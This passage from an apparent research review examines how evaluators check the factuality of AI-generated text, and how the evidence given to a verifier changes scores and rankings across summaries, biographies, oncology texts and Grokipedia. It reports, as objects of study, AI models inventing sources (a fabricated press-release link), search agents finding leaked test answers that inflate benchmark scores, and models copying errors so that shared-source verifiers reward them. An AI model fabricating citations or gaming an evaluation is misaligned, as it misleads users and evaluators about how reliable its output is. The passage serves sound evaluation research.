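The third tier only approximates what the generator read. Goyal and colleagues could see which discussions the system had retrieved, but they had to guess from similarity in meaning which unshown comments mattered. Even with all three tiers, one verifier found no support for 28.8% of the claims and another found none for 11.0%, so the true share of unsupported claims is uncertain.

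The best evidence for this cause is a log of everything the generator retrieved, saved when it wrote the answer. If the supporting passage is in the log but not in the citations, the system failed to show its source. Asking the question again is a poor substitute. Goyal and colleagues submitted each of 10,000 questions three times, about five hours apart. Two runs retrieved exactly the same posts 41.8% of the time for questions from large communities, and only 24.6% of the time for questions from smaller ones. An evaluator who tries to reconstruct the sources later may therefore check the answer against discussions that the generator never saw.

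### The source is newer than the verifier's material

Many evaluations use a fixed copy of Wikipedia so that other researchers can repeat them. Pavlíček and colleagues used the copy distributed with FEVER, a benchmark from 2018. That copy can't support the claim that the software company Synopsys agreed to buy its competitor Ansys, because the companies announced the deal in 2024.

Old material can also make a true claim look false. If a company has replaced its chief executive since 2018, the old copy names the predecessor, and a verifier that ignores the copy's age will mark the new name as refuted. The holder of a job or office can change, unlike a person's birthplace, so a different name in an old source doesn't refute a new one. A verifier that relies on its memory has a similar problem with events after its training data ends.

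An evaluator can compare an event's date with the date of the corpus or the end of the verifier's training data. If "insufficient" and "refuted" verdicts cluster among the most recent claims, an outdated corpus or outdated training data is a likely cause. Setting a common cut-off date also helps. Haque and colleagues told their agents to use nothing published after the matching professional report, which stopped the agents from benefiting from later news.

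### The claim came from the generator's memory

A language model can write a true sentence without consulting any document. Goyal and colleagues gave 1,000 of their questions to two OpenAI models that could search the web but didn't have to. GPT-4o-mini searched the web for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5, from 2025, for 20.0%. Most of the answers therefore came from what the models had learned in training. Newer models may search more often, and these questions were requests for advice, which may lead to fewer searches than other questions.

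When a model answers from memory, the log shows no searches and the prompt contains no documents. An evaluator may well find a source that supports the claim, but usually can't tell which training documents the model learned it from, and many may have contributed. With memory, unlike the other causes, there is no particular document for the evaluator to recover. A citation doesn't reliably show where the claim came from either, since the model may have added it afterwards.

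### Sources that never existed

In all seven cases, the claim could rest on real information. But a model sometimes makes up the source. One report in Haque and colleagues' study put the value of Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at about $35 billion and cited a press release. The claim was true, but the link led to a "not found" page. Haque and colleagues found no copy of it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and concluded that the page had never existed.

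They are probably right, but this is an inference from absence, like the ones about Julia Faye and Kang Ji-hwan. The Wayback Machine doesn't save every page, so a missing copy is only partial evidence. An evaluator could strengthen the case by searching the publisher's site for the same announcement. If the announcement appears at another address, the model may have garbled a real link.

An invented source can't create information asymmetry, because the generator never had that source. The model must have got the $35 billion figure somewhere else, perhaps from its training data or a page it read but didn't cite. The claim is true, but its citation is false.

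### Why "could not open" needs its own label

Haque and colleagues give two other examples of failed citations, in which the cited page did open. In one, a report stated that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares outstanding, which other evidence supported, but the cited article didn't mention the figure. In the other, a report said a British investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the cited government page gave 3 November. A failed check can therefore mean that the source was invented, is behind a paywall, doesn't mention the claim, or contradicts it.

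| Result of the check | What it implies about the citation | What it implies about the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier could not open the page | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| The source does not exist | The citation is false | Nothing by itself |
| The page opens but doesn't address the claim | The citation doesn't support the claim | Little or nothing |
| The page opens and contradicts the claim | The citation doesn't support the claim | The claim is false if the page is right |

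If a pipeline merges the first two results, a system that cites subscription journals looks the same as one that invents references. Training on that score would teach the model to avoid good sources that aren't freely accessible. Filing every dead link under "inaccessible" is the opposite mistake, because it hides fabrication. Haque and colleagues' categories leave some doubt about dead links. They describe the Synopsys link as a hallucinated source, but a link that doesn't open also fits their definition of an unverifiable one.

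Merging "could not open" with "does not say so" causes a different error by turning a technical problem into a finding about the page's contents. Pavlíček and colleagues avoid a similar mistake by recording program failures separately from "insufficient" verdicts. A pipeline that fetches web pages can do the same if it saves the server's response, the date and the text it received. Without the saved text, nobody can later tell whether the verifier read a subscription form or an article that didn't mention Amazon's shares.

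## How much do scores and rankings depend on what the verifier can see?

Researchers can measure how much a score depends on the evidence by changing what the verifier reads while keeping the texts and the verifier fixed. Pavlíček and colleagues did this with single claims by replacing small evidence stores with full ones. Two other studies from 2026 did it with whole texts by competing writers, so their results include rankings as well as scores. A third, on cancer research, found a much larger gap, but the texts it compared differed in several ways.

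### Science news with and without web evidence

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compares human summaries with those of five language models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. It uses about 11,500 source documents from five collections. Each document has one human summary and five model summaries.

FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact each scored every summary. FaStFact is newer and reads full web pages, whereas VeriScore reads search snippets. GPT-5.4 extracted and judged the claims for all four methods. In the main run, the verifier could use the source document and web search results. A second run turned off web search and kept the other steps the same. GPT-5.4 also wrote some of the summaries, which could bias its verdicts, but it had both roles in both runs.

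With the source document as the only evidence, the average scores across the four methods were as follows.

| Collection | Human summaries | Average of five models | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels (CNNSum) | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| Research papers (SciNews) | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| Groups of news articles (DiverseSumm) | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| Conference talks (VISTA) | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
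| EU laws in 24 languages (EurLexSum) | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

On SciNews, the human-written summaries scored lower than those of all five models, but the same summaries scored highest once web evidence was added. On the other four collections, the human summaries scored highest with or without web evidence.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* plots the web-evidence scores but doesn't list them, so the exact size of the swing is unclear. It reports average human leads of 4 to 13 points in the main run. If the SciNews lead falls in that range, web evidence moved the gap by at least nine points.

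Unlike most summaries, the human texts in SciNews are news articles written to explain a research paper to the general public. They average about 25 sentences. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), who introduced the collection in *SciNews*, note that such articles may add explanatory information. In one of their examples, the paper measures brain activity in people who feel sick in virtual reality. The news article opens by describing virtual reality as anything from standing at the edge of a waterfall in Yosemite to fighting tank battles with friends. A verifier that reads only the paper would probably find no support for this description, though few readers would call it an error.

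The scores fit this explanation. On SciNews, the human score is about 14 points below the human average for the other four collections, while the models' score is only about 2 points below their own average for the other four. The models seem to have stayed closer to the paper, even though their SciNews instructions gave them some freedom to explain by asking for plain language and short definitions of technical terms. Their instructions for the other collections told them not to add information.

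The human writers may also have known things that aren't in the paper. The articles come from Science X, a website where researchers or their institutions contribute news about their own work and editors revise it. A university press officer who has interviewed the researcher can add a true detail that isn't in any published source.

FaStFact, one of the four methods, probably made the source-only test slightly less strict, because it lets the verifier judge a claim without reading any evidence if its confidence meets a threshold of 0.995. Some well-known background facts could have passed this way even with web search off. A pipeline that always checked claims against the paper might have given the human articles an even lower score.

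### Could the search have found the human summaries?

The web search could have found the human articles, because Science X publishes them openly. Liu and colleagues collected the articles and their web addresses from the site, but *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* describes no step that removes these pages from the search results. A human article could therefore have been used as evidence for its own claims, which was not possible for the model summaries because they were unpublished.

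This weakens the evidence for why the human lead returned. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* attributes the recovery to accurate background information that the source paper lacks. But a news article can exaggerate a finding, and a published copy of the article would support the exaggeration as well as the facts. Some of the recovery surely comes from ordinary background that many other pages confirm, but how much came from copies is unknown.

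The same study produced texts that could have been used to answer this question. Because the models might have seen the existing human summaries in training, 81 people were paid to write new ones without AI tools, 24 for each collection. None of these were online, but human raters scored them, and the study reports no factuality scores for them with or without web evidence.

The raters, who had the research paper in front of them, preferred the human texts. On a five-point faithfulness scale, they scored the new SciNews summaries 0.45 points above the models' average and the published articles for the same papers 0.37 points above it. By contrast, the source-only scores ranked the human articles below the models. The raters may not have penalised harmless background, or they may have noticed distortions in the model summaries that the automatic methods missed. Either explanation gives some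 reason to doubt that the human articles were less accurate.

The uncertainty about copies affects only the explanation for the recovery, because the source-only scores involved no web search. Those scores ranked the human writers last, so anyone who read only them would have concluded that all five models write more factual science news than people do.

### Earlier evidence that additions can be true

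By 2020, researchers knew that summaries contain true statements missing from their source. That year, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues argued in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that such additions are acceptable if they improve the summary and agree with the document and background knowledge.

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) counted how often the additions were true. They labelled the 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 news summaries written by BART, an early summarisation model. In one case, the news article referred only to "Mr Juncker", while the summary correctly called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.

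| Entities in BART's summaries | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Absent from the article but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Absent from the article and labelled false | 421 | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

Of the 862 entities absent from the articles, 441 (about half) were true. The actual share may be higher, because annotators labelled an entity false when they found nothing online to prove or disprove it. A verifier that read only the articles would have treated all 862 as errors.

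The other half of the additions were mostly wrong, so ignoring everything outside the source would have hidden hundreds of errors. The even split comes from short news summaries written by BART. Today's models make fewer mistakes, and science journalists add material for different reasons, so the share of their additions that are true could be quite different.

### Biographies checked against the web and Wikipedia

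Amatya and colleagues changed the evidence used to check biographies. They trained five versions of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different published method for making models more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. These five models and the original then wrote biographies of the same people.

VeriScore's verifier checked each claim twice, first against ten web search results and then against passages from the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. This comparison covers 489 people who had an article and for whom every model gave an answer.

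The base model's average support rate fell from 35.1% with web evidence to 14.0% with the Wikipedia article. The drop was also about 20 points for the other models that write long biographies. FAITH is an exception because it usually answers in a word or two, averaging 0.6 claims per biography.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how the web-based and Wikipedia-based verdicts on the base model's claims overlapped. The model wrote about 27.6 claims per biography. Web evidence supported 12.0 of them and Wikipedia supported 5.5, and the two verdicts agreed on 72.9% of claims.

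| Evidence that supports the claim | Claims per biography |
|---|---|
| Both web search and the Wikipedia article | about 5 |
| Web search only | about 7 |
| The Wikipedia article only | about 0.5 |
| Neither | about 15 |

The Wikipedia article therefore supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported, which matches the figure Amatya and colleagues give for all the models. Web search supported almost all of the claims that the article supported.

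The choice of evidence affected scores more than the choice of training method. Among the models that write long biographies, KnowRL differed most from the base model with web evidence, by 7 points. Switching from web evidence to Wikipedia changed the base model's score by 21 points.

### Why two training methods moved up

The switch also changed the order. FLAME and FactGRPO were below the base model with web evidence and above it with Wikipedia.

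These changes are less dramatic than the one on SciNews. With web evidence, FLAME and FactGRPO trailed the base model by about one point, which is small enough to be chance. With Wikipedia, both led the base model, but only FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. A developer would therefore conclude that FactGRPO had raised the support rate if they had only Wikipedia, but not if they had only web evidence.

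Gaps in Wikipedia may be only part of the reason. VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even one unrelated to the question. When asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, one FactGRPO model wrote about the Shaolin Temple in China, and web evidence supported at least 84% of its claims. An article about the humorist would be unlikely to describe the temple, so checking claims against the subject's own page removes much of the credit for off-topic facts.

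Amatya and colleagues also tested relevance separately. They kept the web evidence but gave no credit for claims that a language model identified as off-topic. The table shows these results beside those for Wikipedia.

| Model | Support rate, web | Support rate, web, relevant claims only | Position with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.1% | 28.3% | 14.0% support rate |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | Above the base model |
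| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | Did not move above the base model |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | Significantly below the base model |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | Significantly above the base model |

FLAME and FactGRPO move ahead of the base model here too, even though the evidence is unchanged, but neither lead is statistically significant. Part of their rise with Wikipedia may therefore come from losing less credit for off-topic claims. Removing that credit lowers the base model's score by about 7 points, which could explain up to a third of the 21-point drop. The rest must have other causes, such as facts missing from the article or passages the search failed to find.

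The two checks used different search methods as well as different sources. For Wikipedia, a word-matching program searched passages of only 25 words, and in a small audit just 77.5% of the resulting verdicts matched the labels that two human annotators agreed on. The experiment shows how much a complete change of evidence can matter, but not how much of the effect came from Wikipedia's contents and how much from the way the pipeline searched them.

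Some comparisons change little when the evidence changes. Amatya and colleagues also compared a model that FactAlign's developers had released with the model it was trained from, using 190 questions from another benchmark. The score combined the support rate with a measure of how many supported claims each answer contained. The released model led by 2.7 points with web search as evidence and by 3.1 points with an index of 33 million Wikipedia passages.

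Two features of this test probably helped. The verifier could search all of Wikipedia rather than a single article. The two models were also similar, since they wrote about 46 and 45 claims per answer and one was a further-trained version of the other. They probably drew on much the same knowledge, so a change of evidence would have affected both about equally.

### Oncology summaries checked against abstracts

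The largest gap comes from *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), in which ten language models summarised the titles and abstracts of cancer research articles, mostly about prostate cancer. Five models then extracted facts from 105 of the summaries and checked them against the same titles and abstracts. They also checked 121 human plain-language summaries of other cancer papers against those papers' titles and abstracts.

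| | Model summaries | Human plain-language summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Facts extracted | 10,768 | 8,878 |
| Average support from the five verifiers | 88.9% | 61.6% |
| Facts that at least three verifiers rejected | 9.6% | 40.6% |

Stenzl and colleagues call the rejected facts hallucinations, but they checked them only against the title and abstract, so the 40.6% doesn't mean that people get two facts in five wrong.

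The human writers had far more to work from than an abstract. *Making Science Simple* (Goldsack, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how their summaries are produced. At PLOS, a publisher of open-access journals, researchers summarise their own paper in 150 to 200 words. At eLife, a journal of biology and medicine, expert editors write a longer digest, using the full article and the researchers' answers to questions.

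The study compares models that shared their main source with the verifier to people who did not. The models could use only the title and abstract, plus whatever they remembered from training, so their main source was also the verifier's entire evidence set. The PLOS authors knew their own studies firsthand, and the eLife editors had the researchers' answers, which a verifier may be unable to find.

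The content of lay summaries widens the gap. Goldsack and colleagues used a trained classifier to sort the sentences in lay summaries and abstracts by purpose. Background made up 55% to 58% of the lay summaries but only 35% to 41% of the abstracts, while results made up about 18% of the lay summaries and 31% to 35% of the abstracts. More than half of a typical human-written lay summary is therefore background, which abstracts tend to cut short.

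One eLife digest, about genes and severe COVID-19, says that age, gender and race affect a person's susceptibility to infection. The abstract opens with proteins that may raise the risk of severe disease, then describes the genetic methods. If the rest of the abstract doesn't mention age or race either, a verifier that sees only the abstract would reject the digest's claim, however well established it is.

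### Why the oncology comparison is weaker

For SciNews and the biographies, we can compare scores for the same text under two kinds of evidence. Stenzl and colleagues checked each text against only one kind, so we can't tell how the human score would have changed if the verifier had read the full papers.

The model and human texts also covered different papers. To make the collections more alike, Stenzl and colleagues chose human summaries of papers with "cancer" and "patient" in the title or abstract. But that filter lets in laboratory studies of many cancers, while the model summaries came from a literature platform for doctors who treat advanced prostate cancer.

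The genres differ as well. The 88.9% is for scientific summaries, which closely resemble the abstracts they condense, and the 61.6% is for explanations written for the public. The ten models also wrote plain-language summaries, which would have been a fairer match for the human ones, but the headline comparison excludes them.

Stenzl and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the collections may explain some of the 27-point gap, but they argue that its size is evidence of context that the human writers added for lay readers. That is plausible, given who the writers were and how much background they included. But different papers, different genres and real mistakes could all add to the gap, and its size alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

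A hospital study shows that human texts can do well when the evidence contains what their writers used. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared consent documents for 70 patients at a hospital in Beijing. Each patient had one text written by the treating physician and one written by DeepSeek-V4-pro from the same case data. Two other physicians checked every clinical statement against the patient's case data, and a third settled disagreements.

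The reviewers found unsupported information in 19 of the 70 model texts and in none of the physicians' texts. Typically, the model had presented a medically plausible inference as a fact about the patient. The physicians had written their texts after talking with the patients, so they could have included details missing from the records, but the reviewers found none.

The physicians' texts were less complete, which weakens this comparison, because a text with fewer statements has fewer chances to include an unsupported one. On a five-point item about alternative treatments, their median score was 1, compared with 5 for the model's texts. Xie and colleagues also counted texts with at least one unsupported statement rather than measuring a support rate. Still, their result rules out the idea that human writing scores badly regardless of the evidence.

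### How small a difference in coverage can change a ranking

When false support is close to zero, the support rate reduces to $pc$, so generator A outranks generator B when

$$p_A c_A > p_B c_B.$$

On SciNews, when the verifier had only the source document, the human texts scored 93% of the models' average. If the human and model texts were equally accurate, 7% lower coverage for the human texts would be enough to produce this gap. In the oncology study, coverage would have to be 31% lower.

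We can't tell from the scores whether accuracy was equal. The shares of true claims in this table are invented, and the coverage values were chosen to reproduce the SciNews scores.

| | Human texts | Model texts |
|---|---|---|
| **If people are more accurate** | | |
| True claims | 95% | 90% |
| Coverage | 0.725 | 0.823 |
| Support rate | 68.9% | 74.1% |
| **If people are less accurate** | | |
| True claims | 85% | 90% |
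| Coverage | 0.811 | 0.823 |
| Support rate | 68.9% | 74.1% |

The first case needs a difference in coverage of about ten points, and the second needs almost none. A ten-point difference is easy to believe, given how much background the human articles contain. The human articles also regain their lead with web evidence, which favours the first case, but only to the extent that the support came from pages other than copies of the articles.

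Changing the evidence can change a ranking even when the texts stay the same, as it did for SciNews and the biographies. The oncology study is consistent with a large effect but can't isolate it. Rankings are most likely to change when one writer adds more outside material than another, as the science journalists did, or when the scores are nearly tied, as they were for FactGRPO and the base model. Some rankings stayed the same, including the human lead on the other four summary collections and the lead of the released FactAlign model.

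None of the three studies measured what share of the claims was true, so their results don't show which ranking was right. For SciNews, researchers could find out by checking the claims that gained support only from the web against sources independent of the published article. If most of these claims are true, the source-only ranking was misleading, but the models' lead may have been justified if many are exaggerations that only the article and its copies repeat.

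## Why does the support rate rise when generator and verifier share sources?

A generator's support rate rises for two reasons when it works from the same sources as the verifier. The verifier finds support for true claims that it would otherwise have marked unsupported, which makes the score more accurate. It also finds support for false claims that the generator copied from those sources, which inflates the score.

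In an invented example, a generator writes a biography of Marta Ilves from the same encyclopedia article that the verifier will use. The article contains everything the generator writes, so the verifier finds support for every true claim. But the generator also copies the article's misprinted opening date for the Kivi footbridge, 1969, and the verifier marks it as supported.

### How a score can exceed the true accuracy

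Sharing sources raises both coverage, $c$, and false support, $f$, in the formula $S = pc + (1-p)f$. The table uses invented numbers for a generator when 90% of its claims are true ($p = 0.9$). Coverage rises from 0.80 with separate evidence to 0.98 with shared evidence, and false support rises from 0.02 to 0.60.

| Per 100 claims | Separate evidence | Shared evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
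| True and supported | 72.0 | 88.2 | +16.2 |
| False and supported | 0.2 | 6.0 | +5.8 |
| Support rate | 72.2% | 94.2% | +22.0 |

Of the 22-point rise, 16.2 points are legitimate because they come from true claims that the verifier had failed to find support for. The other 5.8 points are inflation, which pushes the score above the true accuracy of 90%. A "supported" verdict also becomes less reliable, as the proportion of supported claims that are false rises from about 0.3% with separate evidence to 6.4% with shared evidence.

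The support rate exceeds the accuracy whenever the false claims that pass outnumber the true claims that fail. If 90% of claims are true and 98% of those pass, this happens when more than 18% of the false claims also pass.

Shared errors also make the score less sensitive to improvement. If the generator cuts its error rate from 10% to 5% and nothing else changes, its support rate rises by 3.9 points with separate evidence but only 1.9 points with shared evidence.

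False support depends on where the errors come from. A shared source rarely supports errors the generator invented, but it always supports errors the generator copied from it. A false support of 0.60 therefore means that roughly six in ten false claims came from the source. As models invent less, copied errors make up a growing share of the total. If the generator in the table stopped inventing anything, its accuracy would rise to 94% and its score to about 98%, but the verifier would still miss all six copied errors.

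Using such a score as a training reward encourages the model to copy the verifier's source, even when a better one is available.

A generator and verifier can share sources by reading the same documents, running the same queries on the same search engine, or training on the same text. The verifier can also find a published copy of the text it is scoring.

### The same documents

Systems that answer from retrieved documents sometimes shorten the documents first, and the verifier may then read the shortened version too. Mody (2026) measured how much this can matter in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 944 questions, each with five retrieved passages. It read the passages in full, as selected sentences, or as a short summary by another model. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, then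 checked the claims in each answer.

| What the generator read | Unsupported by what it read | Unsupported by the original passages |
|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 44% | 44% |
| Selected sentences | 46% | 46% |
| Short summary | 17% | 88% |

An answer that repeats the summary agrees with it, even if the summary misrepresents the passages. Mody calls this "attribution laundering". One answer stated that the retrieved documents did not name a killer and cited a summary that contained the same statement. A verifier that reads only the summary can't tell whether the original passages name the killer.

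The 88% is probably too high. The entailment model checked each part of a summary against the ten source passages that shared the most words with it, and at least one passage had to support the part on its own. It found no such passage for about three fifths of the parts, and claims that relied only on those parts counted as unsupported. The same model then judged the claims, so one weakness could affect both steps. The 44% for full passages also shows that the check rejects many answers even when no summary is involved.

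A different entailment model produced a similar gap on 100 of the questions. Citation precision was 0.78 against the summaries and 0.13 against the originals, compared with 0.86 and 0.12 in the main test. No human checked the verdicts, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### The same search engine and queries

A generator and a verifier that never exchange documents can still read the same pages if they use the same search engine. Suppose a travel site repeats the misprinted date of the Kivi footbridge and ranks first in the results. The generator reads that page and writes 1969, and the verifier finds the same page and agrees.

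The query can make this worse. When the claim itself is the query, as in VeriScore, a search for "The Kivi footbridge opened in 1969" may favour pages that contain the wrong year. *LLMpedia* avoids this by searching only for the subject's name, so the article's claims don't affect which pages the search returns. But a search for "Marta Ilves" is less likely to find the page that settles a claim about one of her bridges.

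A search tool can also mislead both the generator and the verifier by how it describes its results. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 historical documents. The archive holds 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the tool fetched at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". Neither the generator nor the verifier could see that 4,752 were missing.

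Jeffries wrote 30 false answers that matched misleading output of this kind. One was that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three verifiers judged each answer twice, first with the tool's misleading wording and then with wording that disclosed how much the tool had searched, how many results it had left out, or which values were estimates. They accepted the false answers in all 90 cases under the misleading wording and in none under the clear wording.

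Clear wording helped much less in ten other cases, where the false answer gave a document's number as the number of a scanned page. Acceptances fell from 18 to 14 out of 30.

In a control, Jeffries took 46 false answers that models had written after reading the misleading output. Two verifiers judged each one, with and without the missing facts, and answered one of two questions.

| Question | False answers accepted, tool output only | False answers accepted, missing facts added |
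|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

When the verifiers had only the tool output, asking them about correctness instead of support made no real difference, because they had nothing that contradicted the answer. When they also had the missing facts, they still accepted most of the false answers if asked about support. They may have taken that question to be about the tool output alone. They rejected all the false answers only when they had the missing facts and were asked about correctness.

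The verifiers in the control came from different companies than the models that wrote the answers. Developers often use a different company's model as the verifier to avoid bias, but this doesn't help if both models read the same misleading text.

Jeffries deliberately chose cases in which the tool misleads, so these figures don't measure how often that happens in practice. The clear wording also included instructions, such as a warning not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the disclosed facts alone might have changed fewer than 90 verdicts.

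### A copy of the text being scored

If a text is already online, a verifier that searches the web may find it and count it as support for the text's own claims. This could have happened with the human-written SciNews articles in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. One of the study's four methods, SAFE, could search up to five times for each claim, so it had several chances to find a published article.

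A copy of the text supports every claim in it, true or false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the search finds a copy for 20% of the claims, and that for the rest, coverage is 0.80 and false support is 0.02.

| True claims in the text | Support rate without copies | Support rate with copies | Part of the rise from false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.2% | 77.8% | 2.0 of 5.6 points |
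| 50% | 41.0% | 52.8% | 9.8 of 11.8 points |

Copies raise the scores of less accurate texts more than those of accurate ones, so they narrow the gap between good and bad texts as well as raising scores overall. A ranking is even more likely to be wrong if only some of the texts are online, as in the SciNews comparison.

The closest measurements come from a related problem, in which a search agent finds a test's answers online while taking the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) studied this with medical exam questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions. On another benchmark, MedMCQA, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

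Wang and colleagues estimate that finding leaked test answers raised agents' scores by up to 4%. The effect is modest partly because the agents would have answered many of the questions correctly anyway. On MedMCQA, Tongyi DeepResearch was right 97.5% of the time when it had found the answer, and 84.4% of the time when its search had returned only links to sites that host such tests. Some of that difference may arise because widely copied questions are easier. A verifier that finds a copy of the text it is checking could be affected more, because the copy matches the text's claims even when they are wrong, whereas a leaked exam answer is usually right.

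Even when the original page is blocked, a verifier can find the same content elsewhere. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) describes this problem in automated fact-checking, where a search can return a professional fact-check of the claim being tested. Even after researchers exclude that page, the search can still find the verdict through other organisations that checked the same claim or passed on the result. Similarly, when a news article is based on a press release, several sites may carry nearly identical text.

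*ClaimCheck* (2025) accepts only documents published before the claim. This excludes later copies and follow-up coverage, but not a press release issued the day before the article. Glockner and colleagues instead searched web addresses and text for signs of a fact-check. Their filter wrongly caught some pages about a related claim and others that only discussed "fake news" in general. Comparing the wording directly would be a simpler way to detect copied text. A long passage shared by the evidence and the scored text strongly suggests copying, though this test would miss a thorough paraphrase.

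### Text learned in training

A model can also match Wikipedia without retrieving it if Wikipedia was in its training data. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) notes that Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of GPT-3's training text, or 3% of the weighted mix. Developers of newer models rarely publish such figures, but few leave Wikipedia out. When a verifier checks such a model's biographies against Wikipedia, the generator and verifier share a source even though the generator's log contains no searches.

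The verifier's memory can cause the same problem. Two models trained on largely the same web pages may have learned the same mistakes, so a verifier that relies on memory can confirm an error that appears nowhere in its evidence set. ChatGPT's overestimate when it scored its own biographies from memory is an extreme case, because the generator and the verifier were the same model.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's claims came from its memory or from the passages it was given. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the passages and the model's answer, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had relied on memory.

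When six small models read passages edited to contain a false number, between 1.2% and 15.7% of their answers with a clear result came from memory. The rest gave the false number. One model wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967, because the edited passages gave that year. A verifier reading the same passages would mark the claim as supported.

These figures show that models readily copy errors from their sources, which makes false support high. Larger models may copy less blindly. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of the six, reported the false number but also gave the one it remembered and said the source looked wrong. The rates also depend on how implausible the false number is. Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory in 4.6% of cases when the year was two to five years off, and in 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

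Abbas and colleagues then tested whether entailment checks could tell claims from memory apart from claims from the passages. A working check would usually rate the claim from memory as less supported. The main entailment model did so about 51% of the time, no better than chance, and three others did little better.

Abbas and colleagues attribute the higher support rate to the structure of the task rather than to weak verifiers. They argue that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with what it wrote, so a test of agreement can't reveal where the claim came from. This is convincing for ordinary passages. If a model remembers that *Smokey and the Bandit* came out in 1977 and the passage also gives 1977, the passage supports the claim whichever source the model used.

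But the experiment used passages edited to remove the remembered number. The passages about *Smokey and the Bandit* gave the year as 1952, while the model wrote 1977 and cited them. A good verifier should have detected the conflict. For Qwen2.5-7B, the claimed number appeared in the cited passage for none of the 35 claims from memory, but for 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages. The chance-level result therefore also shows that these entailment models are poor at detecting wrong numbers. A stronger verifier would probably do better on the edited passages, but it would still fail on ordinary ones where memory and source agree.

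### Grokipedia, a hard case for the inflation account

Grokipedia is an encyclopedia that borrows heavily from Wikipedia, but it doesn't seem to score well against it. This is unexpected if sharing sources raises the support rate. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025, and its language model Grok writes the articles. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found the encyclopedia "heavily indebted to Wikipedia" at launch. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which about a third of Grokipedia's entries closely resembled their Wikipedia counterparts.

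In February 2026, *LLMpedia* compared Grokipedia with articles that gpt-5-mini had written from memory, using 1,000 of the most-edited subjects on English Wikipedia. A verifier checked up to ten claims per article against the subject's Wikipedia article, and separately against approved websites with Wikipedia blocked.

| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Wikipedia's wording (cosine) | 0.256 | 0.493 |
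| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |
| **Checked against Wikipedia** | | |
| Supported | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Refuted | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Insufficient | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| **Checked against other websites** | | |
| Supported | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Refuted | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Insufficient | 23.0% | 24.9% |

The cosine measures how similar the wording of two texts is, giving more weight to rare words. It is 1 for texts with the same mix of words and 0 for texts with no words in common. Grokipedia is much closer to Wikipedia by this measure, yet Wikipedia supports 6.9 points fewer of its claims.

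Length may explain part of the gap. The ten-claim limit means Grokipedia can't score lower merely because it makes more claims. But its articles are about 80% longer than Wikipedia's, which average 4,105 words on these subjects, so they probably contain many details that Wikipedia leaves out. An article can reuse most of Wikipedia's text, which raises the cosine similarity, and still have a lower support rate because of the material it adds. As a hypothetical example, if 60% of Grokipedia's claims came from Wikipedia and 98% of those were supported, a 51% support rate for the rest would give the observed 79.1%. Length would matter less if the claims came mostly from the opening paragraphs, but the extraction instructions don't specify which part of the article to use.

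Much of the added material probably comes from elsewhere on the web. Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of articles collected in September 2026. Grokipedia cited proportionally fewer academic and news sources than Wikipedia, and more user-generated content and publications by NGOs and think tanks. *LLMpedia*'s verifier blocked Reddit, X, YouTube and Quora, so claims from those sites could easily be labeled "insufficient" in both checks. *What did Elon change?* also found Grokipedia citing conversations with the Grok chatbot. A verifier that accepted those pages would be checking Grok's writing against Grok's earlier answers.

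When the verifier uses other websites instead of Wikipedia, LLMpedia's support rate falls by 9.7 points and Grokipedia's by 5.7, which narrows LLMpedia's lead from 6.9 points to 2.9. This suggests that LLMpedia had benefited more from being checked against Wikipedia. The narrowing also fits the idea that Wikipedia lacks some of Grokipedia's sources, even though Grokipedia's own rate falls. The 2.9-point lead could be partly chance, since it is only about twice its standard error, going by the published spread between articles.

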